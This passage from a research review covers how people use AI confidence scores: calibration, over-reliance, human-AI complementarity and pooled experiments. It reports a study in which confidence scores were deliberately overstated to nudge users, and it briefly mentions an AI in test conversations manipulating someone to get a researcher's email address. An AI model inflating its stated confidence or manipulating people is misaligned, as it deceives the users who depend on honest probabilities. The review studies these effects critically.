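| Person F on low-confidence cases, model on the rest | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |

Person E does best by following the model every time, and she doesn't need a confidence score for that. If she uses the score to divide the work, she loses 1.5 points. Person F gains 7.5 points from the same division. For each kind of case where the person is better than the model, dividing the work adds:

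gain = share of all cases × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)

For Person F this is 0.5 × (70% − 55%). For Person E there is no such kind of case.

A confidence score can still help someone like Person E if she won't always follow the model. If she accepts its answer in a random half of cases, she will be right in 70.5% of them overall. If she instead accepts it in three-quarters of high-confidence cases and a quarter of low-confidence ones, she will be right in 72%. But a gain of 1.5 points is hard to detect. With two groups of 36 people judging 40 cases each, as in the income experiment, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points even if everyone is equally skilled. An experiment of that size could easily show a clear change in reliance but no detectable change in accuracy.

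Person E could also do better if she knew which of her own answers to keep. Suppose she is guessing in nine-tenths of the low-confidence cases and is right in 70% of the remaining tenth, so she is still right in 52% of the low-confidence cases. If she kept her own answer only in that tenth, she would be right in 75.75% of all cases, slightly more than the model.

### Sending people the hard cases

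The cases a model is unsure about may be hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 laypeople with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions about science, long texts, facts that people could look up, and signs of deception.

On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. The best rule that used their confidence scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

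Xu and colleagues also looked at 122 questions on which the model had especially low confidence. It was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Some people answered these questions unaided, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

| | People unaided | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
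| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The model was right on 37.7% of these questions, and unaided people did even worse, which put them in Person E's position. With the two answers in front of them, they did about as well as the model alone. Roughly two-thirds of their improvement came from the 46 questions the model had got right, and the improvement on the other 76 could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people over-relied on the model's suggestions. People adopted one of them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Adopting a suggestion when the model was wrong was not always a mistake, because its other answer was sometimes correct. But people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second. The evidence that suggestions help less when the model is wrong is weaker than it looks, because the 12-point difference in improvement has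 a standard error of about 7 points.

People did better than the model on some kinds of question. In one set of conversations, they noticed when an AI was manipulating someone, for example by trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as disguised links. The model's confidence could not help decide which questions to leave to people, because across the three sets of questions about deception it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each kind of threat to whichever is better at spotting it, but they did not test this.

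Experts are more likely than laypeople to know something the model doesn't, but they can still make mistakes when combining what they know with the model's prediction. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, treated their own readings and the model's predictions as independent. Suppose a radiologist and a model start from even odds, and the same shadow on a scan leads each to odds of 4 to 1 that the patient is ill. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a 94% probability. Since both are reacting to the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

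### Knowing when one is right

To use a model's confidence score well, a reviewer has to compare it with her own chance of being right, which she may misjudge. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied this in three experiments on predicting people's incomes. They measured how far people's confidence was from their accuracy by grouping answers with similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

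Suppose someone is 90% sure of half her answers and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% sure of the rest and gets 60% of those right. Her calibration error is 10 points.

In the first experiment, 94 people saw predictions from a model that was right in 15 of 20 cases. People with larger calibration errors both over-relied and under-relied more. Misplaced confidence may not have been the cause, because people who are bad at the task will tend to have larger calibration errors and also make more mistakes of both kinds. Showing the model's confidence lowered over-reliance, raised under-reliance and left accuracy about the same, much as a general warning might.

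The second experiment, with 241 people and no model, tested three ways to correct people's confidence. One group had to think of reasons they might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, and a third practised with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. The first and third methods reduced calibration error, but people found it tiring to argue against themselves. People who got no help were the most satisfied with their own confidence, although it was the least accurate.

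In the third experiment, 57 people had the practice with feedback and 60 did not. Everyone then gave a first answer, saw the model's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. The people who had practised were more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the model's. They under-relied on the model less than the other group and their final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance was not detectably different.

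Better reliance may have contributed little to that improvement. The practice also taught people about incomes, and their first answers were already right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Seeing the model's predictions did not detectably improve their accuracy. People who start with more right answers also reject fewer right predictions, so what they learned about incomes could also explain the fall in under-reliance. The fairest test is how often people's final answers were right when they had first disagreed with the model, and Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on that measure.

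They also found that siding with the more confident party reduced errors when the model was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was unsure and right or confident and wrong. The last two combinations are common even with calibrated scores. They made up seven of the 20 cases in the first experiment, where the model was right in six of the ten low-confidence cases and wrong in one of the ten high-confidence cases.

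### Overstating the score on purpose

If people use calibrated scores badly, a designer could adjust the scores to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with four yes-or-no tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.

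They first collected thousands of decisions and trained a small neural network to predict how a person's answer would change after seeing advice. They then searched for the altered scores that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. With the log-odds used earlier, the alteration for the recommended answer was

logit(score shown) = *α* × logit(original score) + *β*

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, the score stays the same. If both are 1, a score of 55% becomes 77%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. Altering the score never changes which answer the system recommends. The version that worked best for these people overstated the system's confidence.

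The researchers then randomly assigned 50 new participants per task to see either the original or the altered scores. The altered scores led to more accurate final answers on nearly all of the four tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was too large to be due to chance.

The altered scores probably worked mainly by raising average reliance. People working alone dated 64% of the paintings correctly, while the advice was right on 90%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. This may also explain why Li, Yang and colleagues found the opposite with their city photographs. Overstated scores help people who follow a good model too rarely, but harm people who accept mistakes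 they would otherwise have rejected.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that altered scores can mislead the people who use them, and say their method is not ready for practical use. They present it as evidence that designers should consider how people respond to a model, and suggest that a higher number might nudge people who don't understand what 70% means.

A confidence score altered to nudge people toward more right answers on average could still lead someone to the wrong decision. A doctor may want to order a test when the risk of a disease is only 10%, because missing the disease would be much worse than testing a healthy patient. She needs the real probability to make that choice, and the altered score doesn't give it to her. If she has to justify her decision to a patient or a court, she would also be giving them a false number without knowing it.

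The benefit also might not last once people learn which answers were right, which participants in these experiments never did. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, people who learned the right answers almost completely corrected for overconfident scores within fifty trials. A designer could avoid deceiving users by telling them about the alteration, but people who learned that the photograph system was overconfident then followed it too little.

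### Scores that fit the reviewer

A designer can also change scores without making them false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibrated scores can prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions. They assume that such a person becomes more willing to answer "yes" as either her own or the model's confidence in "yes" rises.

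In an invented example, a loan officer and a model both judge whether borrowers will repay, and both give income too much weight. The model's scores are perfectly calibrated, with 100 borrowers at each score.

| Model's score | Officer leans towards | Borrowers | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 50% | No | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 50% | Yes | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 90% | Yes | 100 | 90 (90%) |

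The officer's judgment is useful overall, since 73% of the borrowers she leans towards repay and only 27% of the others do. But when the score is 50%, she would do best to answer the opposite of what she thinks, which would bring her total to 240 correct answers for the 300 borrowers. No rational person would come up with this rule, because it means treating her leaning towards "yes" as a reason to say "no". If she follows her own judgment at 50%, she gets 220 right in total. The best sensible rule is to give the same answer for every borrower with that score, which gets 230 right.

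The remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The officer would first record which way she leans. The system would then replace the 50% score with 40% if she leans towards "yes" and 60% if she leans towards "no". If she followed these scores, she would be right about all 240. The new scores are not misleading, because they are still calibrated and use more information. But the system needs her opinion first, as well as many past cases with known outcomes for people like her.

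*Alignment* means that the true chance of "yes" doesn't fall when the person's and the model's confidence in "yes" both rise. The model's scores can support good decisions without being perfectly aligned. If the true chance falls by no more than *α* in nearly all cases, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, some sensible decision rule has an average payoff within 2.5*α* of the best possible.

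To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions from Vodrahalli and colleagues' data. The scores for cities were almost perfectly aligned with people's confidence, and cities was the only task where people with advice did better than the advice alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. The other three tasks fit it less well. People with advice almost equalled the advice on incomes, which had the worst alignment, but fell well short of it on paintings.

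Two years later, the same researchers ran an experiment in which the task stayed the same, an online card game played by 703 people (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the pile's cards and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw an AI's calibrated confidence that it was red and could change their guess.

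The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. In the badly aligned group, the sample tended to show too few red cards when the AI's score was too low and too many when it was too high. The sample and the score were therefore misleading in the same direction, as income is in the loan example. Among people whose first guess was not the best one for the pile, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess.

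A designer can't use that difference to estimate the gain from changing the scores, because the groups saw different evidence about the cards. The relevant comparison is with a fourth group, which saw the same kind of misleading samples but scores that the researchers had recalibrated to people's confidence. Recalibration reduced the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but people chose the best guess only about two percentage points more often, and the evidence for this gain was weak among those whose first guess had been wrong. The researchers expect larger gains from finer adjustments with more data.

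### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether a person working with a model usually outperforms both the person alone and the model alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

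| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but in the average experiment, whichever of the person or the AI was better alone also outperformed the two together. The last two rows fit the example of Persons E and F, since someone who is better than the AI overall is more likely to be better where the AI is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such people are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment. They cite a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs,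 they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was well above either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether human-AI combinations did better in experiments that displayed the AI's confidence or explanations. They found no significant difference for either. They suggest that researchers focus less on confidence and explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

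This is a reason to doubt that confidence displays bring large, general improvements, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment, because experiments with and without a display also differ in their tasks, models and participants. The pooled results also varied enormously. If the display helps people like Person F but does nothing for people like Person E, an average over both would hide the benefit. We also can't tell from performance alone whether the scores changed when people followed the model.

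Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual ones. The paper reports no comparison of experiments with and without confidence displays.

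Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. In another condition of Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model split each of the 122 hard questions into smaller ones and passed those on which it had low confidence to people. This seemed to help with questions about long texts and searchable facts, although there were few of each. But every combined majority answer to the deception questions was wrong. The model had split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and people never got a question about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.
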